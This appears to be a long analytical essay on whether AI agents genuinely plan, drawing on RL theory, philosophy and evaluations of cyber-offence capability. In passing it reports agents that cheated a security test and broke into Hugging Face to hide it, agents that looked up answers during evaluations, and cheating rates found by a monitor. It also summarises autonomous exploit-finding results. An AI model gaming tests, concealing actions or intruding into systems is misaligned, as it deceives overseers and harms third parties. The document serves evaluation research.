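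A model-based agent has a model of its environment. The model gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to s′, and the reward in each state. The agent finds the value V of a state by looking ahead:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (R(s′) + γ × V(s′))

For each action, the agent adds the reward in each possible next state to that state's discounted value, then averages the results, weighted by probability. The highest average becomes the value of the current state. Since V is on both sides of the equation, the agent starts with guesses and repeats the calculation until the values settle.

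A model-free agent has no such model. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, which estimates the reward to come, and it normally picks the action with the highest number. After each step it corrects the number for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × (R(s′) + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The outer brackets contain the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in one update.

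Suppose an agent visits the warehouse many times and gets a reward of 1 whenever the lift moves with gate 2 open. A model-based agent values opening gate 2 at 0.9 as soon as it knows what the two controls do and what earns the reward. A model-free agent starts with every number at 0, and η is 0.5. On its first visit it happens to open gate 2 and call the lift, which raises the number for calling the lift to 0.5. The number for opening the gate stays at 0 because the agent updated it before the number for calling the lift had risen. It rises to 0.225 on the second visit and approaches 0.9 after many more, and by then the two agents behave alike.

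Then the lift loses power. Both agents open gate 2 and call the lift, but nothing happens. The model-based agent changes one entry in its model and recalculates the value of opening gate 2 as zero. The model-free agent lowers its value for calling the lift from 1 to 0.5 but leaves its value for opening the gate at 0.9. On the next visit it opens the gate again, which lowers that value only to 0.675.

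Some methods fall between these two. An agent using the successor representation stores how often it expects to visit each state if it keeps behaving as it does now, again with a discount for delay. It multiplies these figures by the current rewards and adds up the results to get a value. It can revalue everything immediately if the rewards change, but if a route closes, its stored figures are wrong and it has to relearn them slowly. "Scale" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because how quickly the agent adapts depends on what has changed.

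Planning can also turn into habit. Looking ahead takes time, so an agent that keeps reaching the same answer may do better to store it. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) trained two networks together. A penalty on complexity kept one network simple, and the other could override it but was penalized for departing from its choices. In one task, a cue named one of two destinations, one of which came up more often. The simple network learned to ignore the cue. The agent followed the cue when both networks were running, but always went to the more common destination when the researchers disabled the more capable network.

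In this experiment, goal-directed behaviour produced a habit, though a network could in principle follow such a cue without looking ahead. The maze models that Kambhampati's group trained are a closer example, because A\*, a search algorithm, found the paths in their training data. The same could be true of the published investigations that sceptics think agents draw on. The investigators thought hard about where to look next, so a heuristic that a model learned from their reports would derive from their planning.

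If so, the agent does what the sceptics say it does, and it works for the reason their opponents give. But we can't infer what the agent is doing now from the origin of its habits. A clerk who looks up a logarithm isn't doing the calculation that produced the table. We can't infer it from the training method either, since the Sokoban agent learned by a model-free method and still formed plans internally. Treating planning as a matter of degree is a good reason to stop asking for a yes or no, but it leaves open which changes an agent adjusts to and how quickly.

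### The view that only the mechanism counts

Someone who accepts Ned Block's argument about the lookup machine may conclude that behavioural tests can never show planning. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Lucy Suchman (1985), an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, presented the difficulty as a dilemma. She imagined a device that behaves exactly like an intelligent actor. If the process behind the behaviour matters too, we need a way to tell whether the device's process is the same as the actor's. If matching inputs and outputs is enough to tell, we are back to judging by behaviour, and if it isn't, we have no behavioural test.

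The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf also think the process matters. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), they compare a model that stores a giant table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition. They argue that only the second is competent at addition, even if no human adds the way it does.

However, behaviour can still expose the model with the table in their example, because it will fail on sums that aren't in the table. Block's machine avoids this only because its table is complete, which no real model's could be. Any heuristic a real model could learn will have gaps, and an experimenter can look for them. No behavioural test can prove that an agent plans, but, as in most science, a series of tests can make every other explanation we have thought of unlikely.

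Looking inside the model doesn't avoid the problem either. Millière and Rathkopf warn that people can decode a feature or circuit that contributes little to what the network does. To find out whether it matters, researchers have to alter it and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

A network may also contain more than one mechanism for the same task. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small networks that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Even after a network had formed a general method, answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering until a later stage of training. A researcher examining the network's internals before then could have found both mechanisms, but would still have had to work out which one produced a particular answer.

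In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone recommends studying both a system's behaviour and its internal representations. He defends behavioural evidence on practical grounds, using the example of image-recognition networks, which sometimes make bizarre mistakes on slightly altered pictures. Researchers who visualised the networks' internal representations concluded that these were at odds with human perception, but that didn't explain how the difference arose. Much of the later progress came from testing how people and machines responded to the pictures.

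### Agency as choosing one's own goals

Enrique Fernandez Macias, a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, thinks it is a mistake to call AI systems "agents". In an essay for Social Europe in September 2026, he defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals". His test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. By this standard, even the most capable AI agents are only very sophisticated instruments.

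He applies the test to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They were taking a security test in which, by his account, 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected a scorer to read their records and mark them down. There was no such scorer. The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how it worked and to hide what they had done.

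Fernandez Macias sees this as extreme obedience. He writes that real agents would have questioned such absurd tasks or tried to escape to be free. He anticipates the objection that people follow absurd orders too, and replies that they have to overcome their own judgement or discomfort to do so, which is why we hold them responsible. AI systems, in his view, have nothing to overcome, so the responsibility stays with whoever set their goals.

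He may be right about responsibility, but planning and choosing one's goals are different abilities, so agentic capability doesn't depend on who chose the goal. The lift engineer may plan every step of her inspection even though her employer sent her to look for a faulty interlock. Someone with a free evening can choose how to spend it and then do what they always do, without planning.

The essay's account of the break-in contains some evidence of planning. The agents expected an obstacle they had not met and acted in advance to get around it. Their expectation was false, but an agent can plan using a mistaken model of its environment. A sceptic can reply that we know what the agents expected partly from their messages to one another, which are self-reports.

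Refusal is also hard to use as a test. A minority of the agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical. Fernandez Macias attributes this to random variation, because the same models refused in some runs and took part in others. That doubt is reasonable, but it means a refusal alone isn't enough to pass his test. He could instead ask whether refusals become more common as the reasons for refusing get stronger. Even then, the model might be refusing out of habit, because developers can train models to refuse certain requests. His other sign of agency, an attempt to escape, assumes that any agent with its own goals would want to be free.

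Other writers define agency differently. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* defines it as "the initiative to act" and counts the same break-in as important evidence of it. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper (2026), emphasises that acting is a way of learning and treats agency as central to how AI systems become more intelligent. An earlier paper by Fernandez Macias (2026), *Notes on agency, automation, and AI*, describes the agentic part of human work as interpreting situations, using judgement, adapting and innovating. The Hugging Face agents fit that description much better than the one in his essay. We don't need to settle on a definition here, because none of these explains how the agents chose their actions.

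### The view that the human standard is unfair

Firestone focuses on the distinction, introduced in linguistics by Noam Chomsky, between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has slipped but still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air. They seem to know about falling objects but have poor control of their hands.

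Firestone wants the same care in comparisons between people and machines. Researchers can impose human limits on the machine, impose the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Zhou and Firestone took the second approach with image-recognition networks that had confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", a mistake that seemed to show they saw nothing as people do. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people saw such patterns and had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

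Language models have faced unfair comparisons too. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The required answer format can also hide an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can't reply in the required format, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show that it has the ability being tested.

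Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. An agent might fail only because its harness had deleted something it needed. They use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method must lack generality if it differs from the human one. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner named anthropofabulation, which is judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability. People with this bias treat a model's mistake as proof of incompetence but a person's mistake as a slip.

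Suchman's work suggests that our picture of human planning may be inflated in this way. She begins by comparing European navigators with those of the Truk islands in the Pacific. The European charts a course and tries to stay on it. The Trukese navigator starts with only a destination and steers by the wind, waves, stars and whatever else he notices. He can point to where he is going at any moment, but he can't describe his route.

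Suchman argues that all purposeful action is basically improvised. In her view, plans help people think and talk about what they do but don't control it. A plan has to be vague beforehand because nobody can foresee the circumstances. Afterwards, people describe what they did as if it had followed a plan and leave out the improvising. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can omit most of the landscape because the traveller can look around. If she is right, it would be unfair to deny that an AI agent can plan just because its log is full of improvisation.

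Her book also gives a reason to be careful about finding plans in a log. In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students found coherent advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. Someone who already believes that an agent had a plan could easily make the same mistake when reading forty of its actions.

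Suchman's account makes an exception for activities that break down. She writes that people then stop to deliberate, and she counts unfamiliar equipment as a kind of breakdown. Twelve unlabelled controls are unfamiliar equipment, so we would expect a person in the agent's position to deliberate. She adds that the rules people form at such moments still depend on skills they have never put into words.

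Suchman's argument is also about plans as descriptions, and an agent can plan without describing its plan. The Trukese navigator can point towards an island he can't see, which suggests that he has some internal representation of where it is. If he uses it to work out where a change of heading would take him, he is planning, even though he keeps revising his course. In the expanded edition of *Plans and Situated Actions*, she asks when and how people treat the difference between humans and machines as relevant. Answering that question would help us understand people, but it wouldn't explain an agent's choices.

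The demand for fairness could also become an excuse for any failure. To avoid this, anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle should name it, remove it and see whether performance recovers. In one dispute, language models did worse on letter puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting, which models do badly without a tool. If they are right, giving a model a counting tool should restore its performance.

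A fair test sometimes confirms that people and AI systems differ in ability, so obstacles in the test can't explain every failure. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that had to judge whether two shapes were the same. Limited visual acuity couldn't explain their failure, and people and networks chose between the same two labels. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. These networks were older, and newer systems may do better.

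Even a fair comparison with people would not settle whether an AI model can plan. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point when looking for abilities in machines, but not as conditions that a machine must meet. The definition of planning doesn't mention people, so an agent could be planning even if it did so worse than any engineer, or in a way that no engineer would recognise.

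### What remains to find out

Someone could accept the best points of all four views and still not know why the agent in the warehouse opened gate 2. To find out, they would need to check whether its training included panels like this one, and whether it changes its actions as soon as a gate jams or the lift loses power. They would also need to check whether anything inside the model represents what a press will do, and whether altering that representation changes which control the agent presses. If the agent explains how it found the fault, they would need to check whether the explanation is accurate and faithful.

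## Whether the system was unfamiliar to the model

Most real systems are partly familiar to a model and partly new, so how strongly an agent's success suggests that it did more than match patterns depends on which parts were new.

### Four degrees of novelty

The smallest step away from the training data is a new instance of a known system. In the warehouse, the panel might be of a make that appears thousands of times in the data, but this time the fault is at gate 3. An agent that finds the fault can't be repeating a stored answer, but it could still be following a stored routine that works on every panel of that make.

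A known structure can also have new labels. The gates might be called "shutters" and the lift a "hoist", while the wiring stays the same. If the agent still succeeds, it doesn't depend on particular words (researchers also use relabelling to test planning). Success doesn't rule out pattern matching as Chang and colleagues define it, because replacing "shutters" with "gates" makes the panel familiar again.

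In a system with a new structure, the parts affect one another in a way that the training data doesn't cover. For example, the lift ignores all calls while a certain belt is running. An agent with a routine for ordinary panels would open each gate, see the lift stay still, and report that every interlock works. An agent that finds the fault therefore isn't following a routine for the whole panel. It could still be using the sceptic's short templates, because each part is familiar and the agent might choose the next template by resemblance.

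The last degree of unfamiliarity is a new kind of flaw. For example, each interlock works by itself, but opening gates 1 and 3 together makes the controller treat both as closed, and no text in the training data describes a fault like that. A model that finds this flaw can't have done so by checking against a list of known faults.

Even if the system was unfamiliar, the agent might have found the fault by luck or brute force. There are only 1,320 ways to press three different controls in order, and two of them expose the fault. Unfamiliarity makes it less likely that the agent relied on memory, but to judge whether it searched blindly, we also need to know how many things it tried.

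A system can also be only partly unfamiliar to the model. For instance, a famous program can appear many times in the training data and still contain a flaw that nobody has noticed.

### Keeping the answers from the model

The simplest safeguard against contamination is to test a model on flaws that became public after its training data ends, so that it can't have read reports of them in training. But it may have read reports of the same mistakes in other programs, and an agent with internet access can look up the new reports during the test. The cut-off date can also change between versions of a model. UK AISI received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of testing the first, and it warns that later versions of one model can differ meaningfully in what they can do.

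Private tests are harder to leak. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe a set of visual puzzles in which every puzzle follows a different logic. They keep 120 of these fully private. They have run another 120 on commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the companies' computers, so they treat that set as carrying some risk of leakage. (ARC-AGI-3, the later set of games, also has private sets.)

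Keeping the puzzles private doesn't remove their main worry. They argue that the performance of current models depends on how well training covered the general area of a task, and that this creates new forms of contamination. A model may solve a private puzzle it has never seen because it trained heavily on similar ones.

A private environment can also reveal information about itself. UK AISI ran an agent on a closed-off test computer and found that the agent could name the organisation, infer who one of the human operators was, and reconstruct a timeline of some of the research.

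Another option is to write new code and plant flaws in it. Google's security company Mandiant does this to grade a tool that searches source code with a chain of AI agents. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports Mandiant's August 2026 explanation that models may have seen public collections of flaws in training and could be recalling the answers instead of reasoning. According to SecurityBrief, human experts verify the planted flaws, and a grading process compares the tool's findings with the known answers before people review the results.

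People plant the kinds of flaw they already know about, so a model can have read about the same mistakes many times even though the code is new. Mandiant's tool found over 100 serious flaws in real code in two days during one investigation, but this is limited evidence of planning because much of the direction comes from Mandiant's consultants. They wrote the rules that the tool's agents check findings against, and they reproduce every confirmed finding. A person also approves the initial analysis of each codebase.

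Finally, testers can audit what the agent looked up. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the institute used a language model to read the full record of each run and flag actions that broke the rules, including searches for published solutions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The rates cover all kinds of attempted cheating and are lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases.

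UK AISI also has people review the logs by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated its published results. That assurance is reasonable, but reviewers can only find what is in the logs. The logs would show a search query, but the only sign of an answer memorised in training might be that the agent goes to the flaw suspiciously fast.

### Twenty thefts with the records left open

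a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes a test whose result changed completely after an audit. The test used financial programs that run on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. These programs hold money and calculate prices automatically, and thieves have sometimes profited by distorting a price. The testers took 20 past thefts of this type from a public collection and gave each target to an ordinary coding agent, Codex running GPT-5.4.

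The agent was told which program to examine, where in the ledger's history to start, and what general type of flaw to look for, but not how the flaw worked. It had to write an attack, which the testers ran on a copy of the ledger. The attack counted as a success if it made more than $100.

The agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases. This impressed the testers until they found that it had based its attacks on records of later transactions, including the real thefts. It had looked these up through a service they had given it for reading the programs' source code.

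The testers cut off the outside network, leaving the agent with only the source code and a copy of the ledger fixed at the starting point. The agent then succeeded in 2 of the same 20 cases.

With only 20 cases, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Closing the network may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation, but it did not remove what GPT-5.4 had learned in training. The thefts were already public, and the model may have trained on accounts of some of them, so memory could have contributed even to the two remaining successes.

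The testers then wrote guidance for the agent from their analyses of the same 20 thefts, to see how well it could do with something close to the answers. It succeeded in 14 cases. In all the failures, it identified the central flaw but didn't turn it into a profitable attack. In one of them, it assessed each source of profit separately, decided that none would cover the cost, and didn't consider combining them.

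That failure fits Kambhampati's distinction between knowing what actions do and assembling them into a plan. The agent's success at identifying flaws is less informative, because its instructions named the type of flaw. Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability. When the testers lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100, the agent pursued the same strategies for longer and succeeded more often. It had been giving up because it underestimated what it could earn.

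a16z crypto is an investor in the cryptocurrency business, so it isn't a neutral tester. It did, however, publish the mistake in its own first result, and the corrected result is much less dramatic.

### The 32-step network

UK AISI's main test of long attacks is a private simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

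AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that the first version of Mythos Preview completed the network in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the network in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second network, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

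The later results on the 32-step network are for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. A joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the leading models. It got about halfway, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. None of the post titles UK AISI had listed by 25 November 2026 mention a newer result on this network.

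Because the network is private, Mythos Preview can't have replayed a stored attack on it, but the weaknesses were of familiar kinds. The network also had no defenders, and the agent wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. Wrong guesses only used up tokens, and each run had 100 million of them. These conditions are close to those in which guessing with a checker works well.

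A small improvement in reliability, without better planning, would be enough to explain the newer version's rise from 3 completed runs to 6. If every step had the same chance of success and one failure ended the run, an agent with a success rate of about 96.3% per step would finish 3 runs in 10, and one with a rate of about 98.4% would finish 6. The difference could also be luck, since each version had only ten runs, but the newer version's success on the second network makes that less likely.

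The failures are just as hard to interpret. UK AISI points out that when a model stalls, the number of steps it completed doesn't show whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep planning over a long task. To tell which it lacked, a tester could give the stalled model the result of the step it was stuck on. If the model then carried on to the end, it probably lacked the security skill.

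*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026 by the model-testing company Irregular, reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 security challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular did the work with OpenAI. Tests on real systems are more convincing than tests on simulated ones, but the code and manuals for real systems are often public, so the model may have already read them.

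### Flaws that nobody had reported

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is an extreme example of a familiar system. Its code is public, and so are decades of discussion about it. Any large model has very likely trained on much of both, so only the flaws can be unfamiliar to it.

Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports on a study that OpenAI published in autumn 2026. OpenAI's agent identified 2,308 candidate flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them, about three in four. It wrote 948 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that could give a user with limited access almost full control of a machine. OpenAI says the agent also discovered at least 10 previously unknown exploitation techniques. The work cost about $1.21 million at the company's prices for using the model.

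A model can't have recalled a description of a flaw that nobody had described, so testing on such flaws guards against recall better than relying on a cut-off date. But a model trained on thousands of reports of kernel flaws could recognise a new flaw of a familiar kind. The total also doesn't show how many places the agent searched for each flaw it found. With that budget and a way to check each candidate, an agent could find many flaws without much foresight. The agent failed to reproduce 584 candidates, which suggests that checking mattered.

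The 10 techniques are more interesting because a new way to exploit a flaw, though not a new kind of flaw, should be about as hard to produce from memory. But OpenAI itself judged them to be new, and a technique that is absent from the literature can still be a simple combination of two that are in it. Outside experts could compare each technique with the most similar published ones and assess how much the agent still had to work out. This would roughly measure what Chollet calls generalization difficulty.

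The number of flaws a model finds also depends heavily on the target. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone whose job is to break into systems with permission), compares two results for Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, but it found 271 of the 423 security flaws that the Firefox browser's developers fixed in April 2026. cURL probably had fewer flaws left to find, because people and other AI tools had already checked it very thoroughly and it does far less than a browser.

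UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found a zero-day vulnerability in 11 minutes*, which draws on Ars Technica, relays Amazon's November 2026 account of real attackers using similar agents. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) The attackers ran their agents in Cairn, a freely available harness for automated security testing, and apparently gave them only a list of addresses and a goal. On a university server in East Asia, the agents began studying a medical imaging program and about 11 minutes later could write files anywhere on the server.

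Amazon found no earlier mention of that flaw and no fix for it. But the flaw belonged to a well-known class that Mandiant's agents routinely look for. An agent with a good checklist might have found it just as quickly.

The same agents also attacked one server for more than 16 hours without getting in. On another, they spent over six hours unsuccessfully trying 30,000 combinations of login details, which looks much more like blind search than planning. But Amazon's account doesn't establish that either server had a way in, and a good planner would fail on a secure server too. News reports are also more likely to cover successes like the 11-minute one. UA.News cites a broader count from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which linked Cairn to 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and said that at least 10 of them had been breached.

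### Small models and the search for the right code

A dispute over Mythos Preview also centers on how much a familiar kind of flaw can explain. When Anthropic announced the model, it described flaws that had gone unnoticed in major software for ten or twenty years, and in one case for 27. AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, replied within days. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE researcher Stanislav Fort, argued that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis.

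For two of the flaws, both in operating systems, Fort cut out the relevant code, added some context, and gave it to eight models in a single prompt with no tools. All eight spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, in which a program copies in more data than it has room for, a mistake programmers have been making for decades. The flaw in OpenBSD depends on how very large numbers wrap around, and only one model fully worked it out.

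After a reader's challenge, Fort also gave models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. The six models he lists, run three times each on both versions, reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. If one function in 1,000 had such a flaw and the models behaved the same way everywhere, they would raise about 666 false alarms for every real flaw. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than a repaired function that closely resembles a broken one. Even so, models like these depend heavily on being pointed to the right function.

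Fort acknowledges that he wasn't testing whether the models could find flaws in a whole codebase, which his critics think is the hard part. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that Fort's OpenBSD prompt told the models which operations to think about. Semgrep's *Mythos* objects more generally that finding a flaw after someone else has announced it means little without a false-alarm rate and some evidence that the method works elsewhere.

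In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, which also sells tools for checking code, gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw, eight times per model, and asked them to find the vulnerability. On OpenBSD, none produced a completely correct finding. One model named the right function in all eight runs but listed it as the main problem only once.

Other results weaken the reply. *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, from another vendor, Vidoc Security, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and that Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD one. They only partly reproduced two flaws in other programs. Opus 4.6 was also one of the models in Semgrep's test, so the difference in results presumably comes from the prompts, the harness or how each company graded the answers.

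AISLE's *System Over Model* then addressed the objection. A simple program sent code from an entire codebase to small models without telling them where to look, and the models detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests. AISLE also claims to have found new, confirmed flaws in FreeBSD, but the penetration tester's review notes that AISLE doesn't claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar independently ran the program on about 50 files with two small models, and both seemed at first to have missed the FreeBSD flaw.

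How each system finds the code matters more to the question of planning than who wins this dispute. AISLE's program looks everywhere, so it doesn't need to work out where to look. Fort says Anthropic's harness ranks files by how exposed they are to attack, then checks whether a suspected flaw crashes the program. Locating the right code is hard, but searching enough of the code and checking suspected flaws reliably can make much of the foresight unnecessary. Better evidence of planning would be a log in which the agent used what it learned from one file to choose the next, and found the flaw after reading a small fraction of the code.

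Models differ more when they have to turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost never succeeded at writing exploits on its own, while Mythos Preview often did. In a test of this kind in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the leading US models gained full control in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder. An exploit may need many steps that depend on one another. Even with guidance, the agent in the a16z crypto test failed to profit in 6 of the 20 cases, although it had identified the flaw each time. A sceptic can attribute the better results to a larger stock of templates, but would then have to explain how the model chooses templates that fit together.

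## Whether behaviour changes as planning predicts when the task changes

A sceptic can explain almost any single success by appealing to a large stock of templates, but it is harder to explain that way how an agent responds when someone changes the task. An agent that plans chooses actions for their consequences, so its behaviour should change when the consequences change, even if the task looks the same. If the agent is instead matching the task to familiar patterns, its behaviour should change when the task looks different, even if every action still has the same result. An experimenter can change either the consequences or the appearance of the task while holding the other fixed.

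In the warehouse, the changes might look like this:

| Change | An agent that plans | An agent with a learned heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| The owner bricks up gate 2, so a fault there no longer matters | Stops testing gate 2 | Goes on testing it |
| Gate 1 jams open once anyone opens it, and the reset no longer works | Leaves gate 1 until last | Starts with gate 1 as usual |
| The gates become "shutters" and the lift a "hoist" | Carries on as before | Does worse, unless the heuristic covers the new words |
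| A broken wire keeps gate 2 shut, and the task is to test all three interlocks | Reports that the task is impossible | Writes the usual report on three gates |

These are only tendencies, since a planner can slip and a heuristic can be rich enough to cover some of the changes.

### Making the goal worthless

Bricking up gate 2 is a form of outcome devaluation, a test psychologists developed for animals. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. Then, in sessions without the lever, they paired the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, they returned the lever and counted how often the rats pressed it, without delivering any food.

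The test works because no food arrives when the rat presses the lever. A rat that pressed, got the food and disliked it could learn to stop by trial and error. Without the food, it has reason to press less only if it connects the lever with the food and the food with being ill. Adams and Dickinson's rats did press less. But *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) notes that animals with a lot of practice often keep responding. Psychologists call that behaviour habitual.

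Stopping doesn't prove planning either. Carvalho and colleagues point out that an animal could pass the test with a successor representation, a stored record of where its usual behaviour leads. This would let it adjust to changed rewards but not to a closed route, so an experimenter needs to test both changes. A planner should adjust to both, and a model-free learner to neither.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation test for AI agents in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* but don't run it. Two identical copies of an agent would earn rewards for responding to cues, one training briefly and the other for a long time. The experimenters would then devalue one outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the copies it is now worthless, and test both without feedback.

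The design is meant to compare two theories of compulsive behaviour, but it would also help here because it separates two reasons for failing. If the agent never learned which response produces which outcome, both copies should keep responding and do badly when asked about the outcomes. If the failure comes from habit, only the copy with long training should keep responding, and it should still answer the questions correctly.

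Telling the agent that the outcome has lost its value makes the test weaker. A language model that reads "this outcome is now worthless" may stop pursuing the outcome because the sentence resembles an instruction. Its training data also probably includes descriptions of devaluation experiments. Schulz and Scheuber would ask other language models to predict the result from the text alone, and would treat any result those models predicted as uninformative.

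Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a test with a similar logic. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model, move through a grid towards a goal square, with the whole grid in view. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were wrong, but three quarters of those were towards the key.

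In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs. This is weaker evidence of a habit than the detours in the first grid. A planner could also favour the path with the key, since both paths were equally short, but the detours added moves and gained nothing. Neither test is strict devaluation, because the experimenters never rewarded the agent for collecting keys and then withdrew the reward. The agent's tendency to collect keys presumably came from the model's earlier training.

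Tests that only measure how persistently a model pursues a goal can't distinguish habit from deliberation. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses counting how many times a model measures a height before settling on an estimate. The paper acknowledges that models can get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count could come from either habit or deliberation.

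### Blocking the route

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the agent's first plan always fails. The agent answers questions by calling functions from a library of 4,450, and each of the 830 questions has at least two separate solutions. When the agent calls its first function towards a solution, the experimenters disable that function but leave another solution available.

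The experimenters tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several Llama and Qwen models. The models could often find the right function, but they had trouble finding a replacement when it stopped working, even when they were given all the necessary functions and didn't have to search for them. Larger models scored higher overall, but every model did worse when a function it needed failed.

A planner might also do worse here, because the second route could be harder. One solution uses a single function, while the other combines two or more. Wang and his co-authors report that the number of calls in the backup plan didn't affect how hard a problem was, which answers part of this objection. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may be weak evidence about current agents.

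### Changing the names

Relabelling tests the opposite prediction, that a planner should do equally well when only the names in a task change. The best-known test of this kind is PlanBench, which Kambhampati's group published in 2023. Its main problems come from Blocksworld, where the model must rearrange stacks of blocks, and its "Mystery" versions give the objects and actions unrelated names. Early models did badly on the ordinary problems and failed almost completely on the relabelled ones. These results became a standard argument that language models can't plan.

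PlanBench is now mainly of historical interest. Its Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks, and the shortest solutions take at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues used problems with up to 477 blocks, some of which needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains (kinds of problem), with the rules written in a formal planning language. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The experimenters then replaced every name with a random string and ran the tests again. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 360:

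| | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a dedicated planning program | 234 | 234 |

Relabelling still lowers the models' scores, but much less for the best model than for the others. On tasks with ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It nearly matched the program on relabelled tasks. Scorpion Maidu needs far less computing power, but this has little bearing on whether Gemini plans.

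Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's written reasoning to check whether it still recognised the original problems. In four domains, it often identified the problem from its structure, for example by inferring that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. It never did so in the other four. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost much more in the domains it didn't recognise. By the paper's figures, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Gemini could still have used a familiar pattern without naming it.

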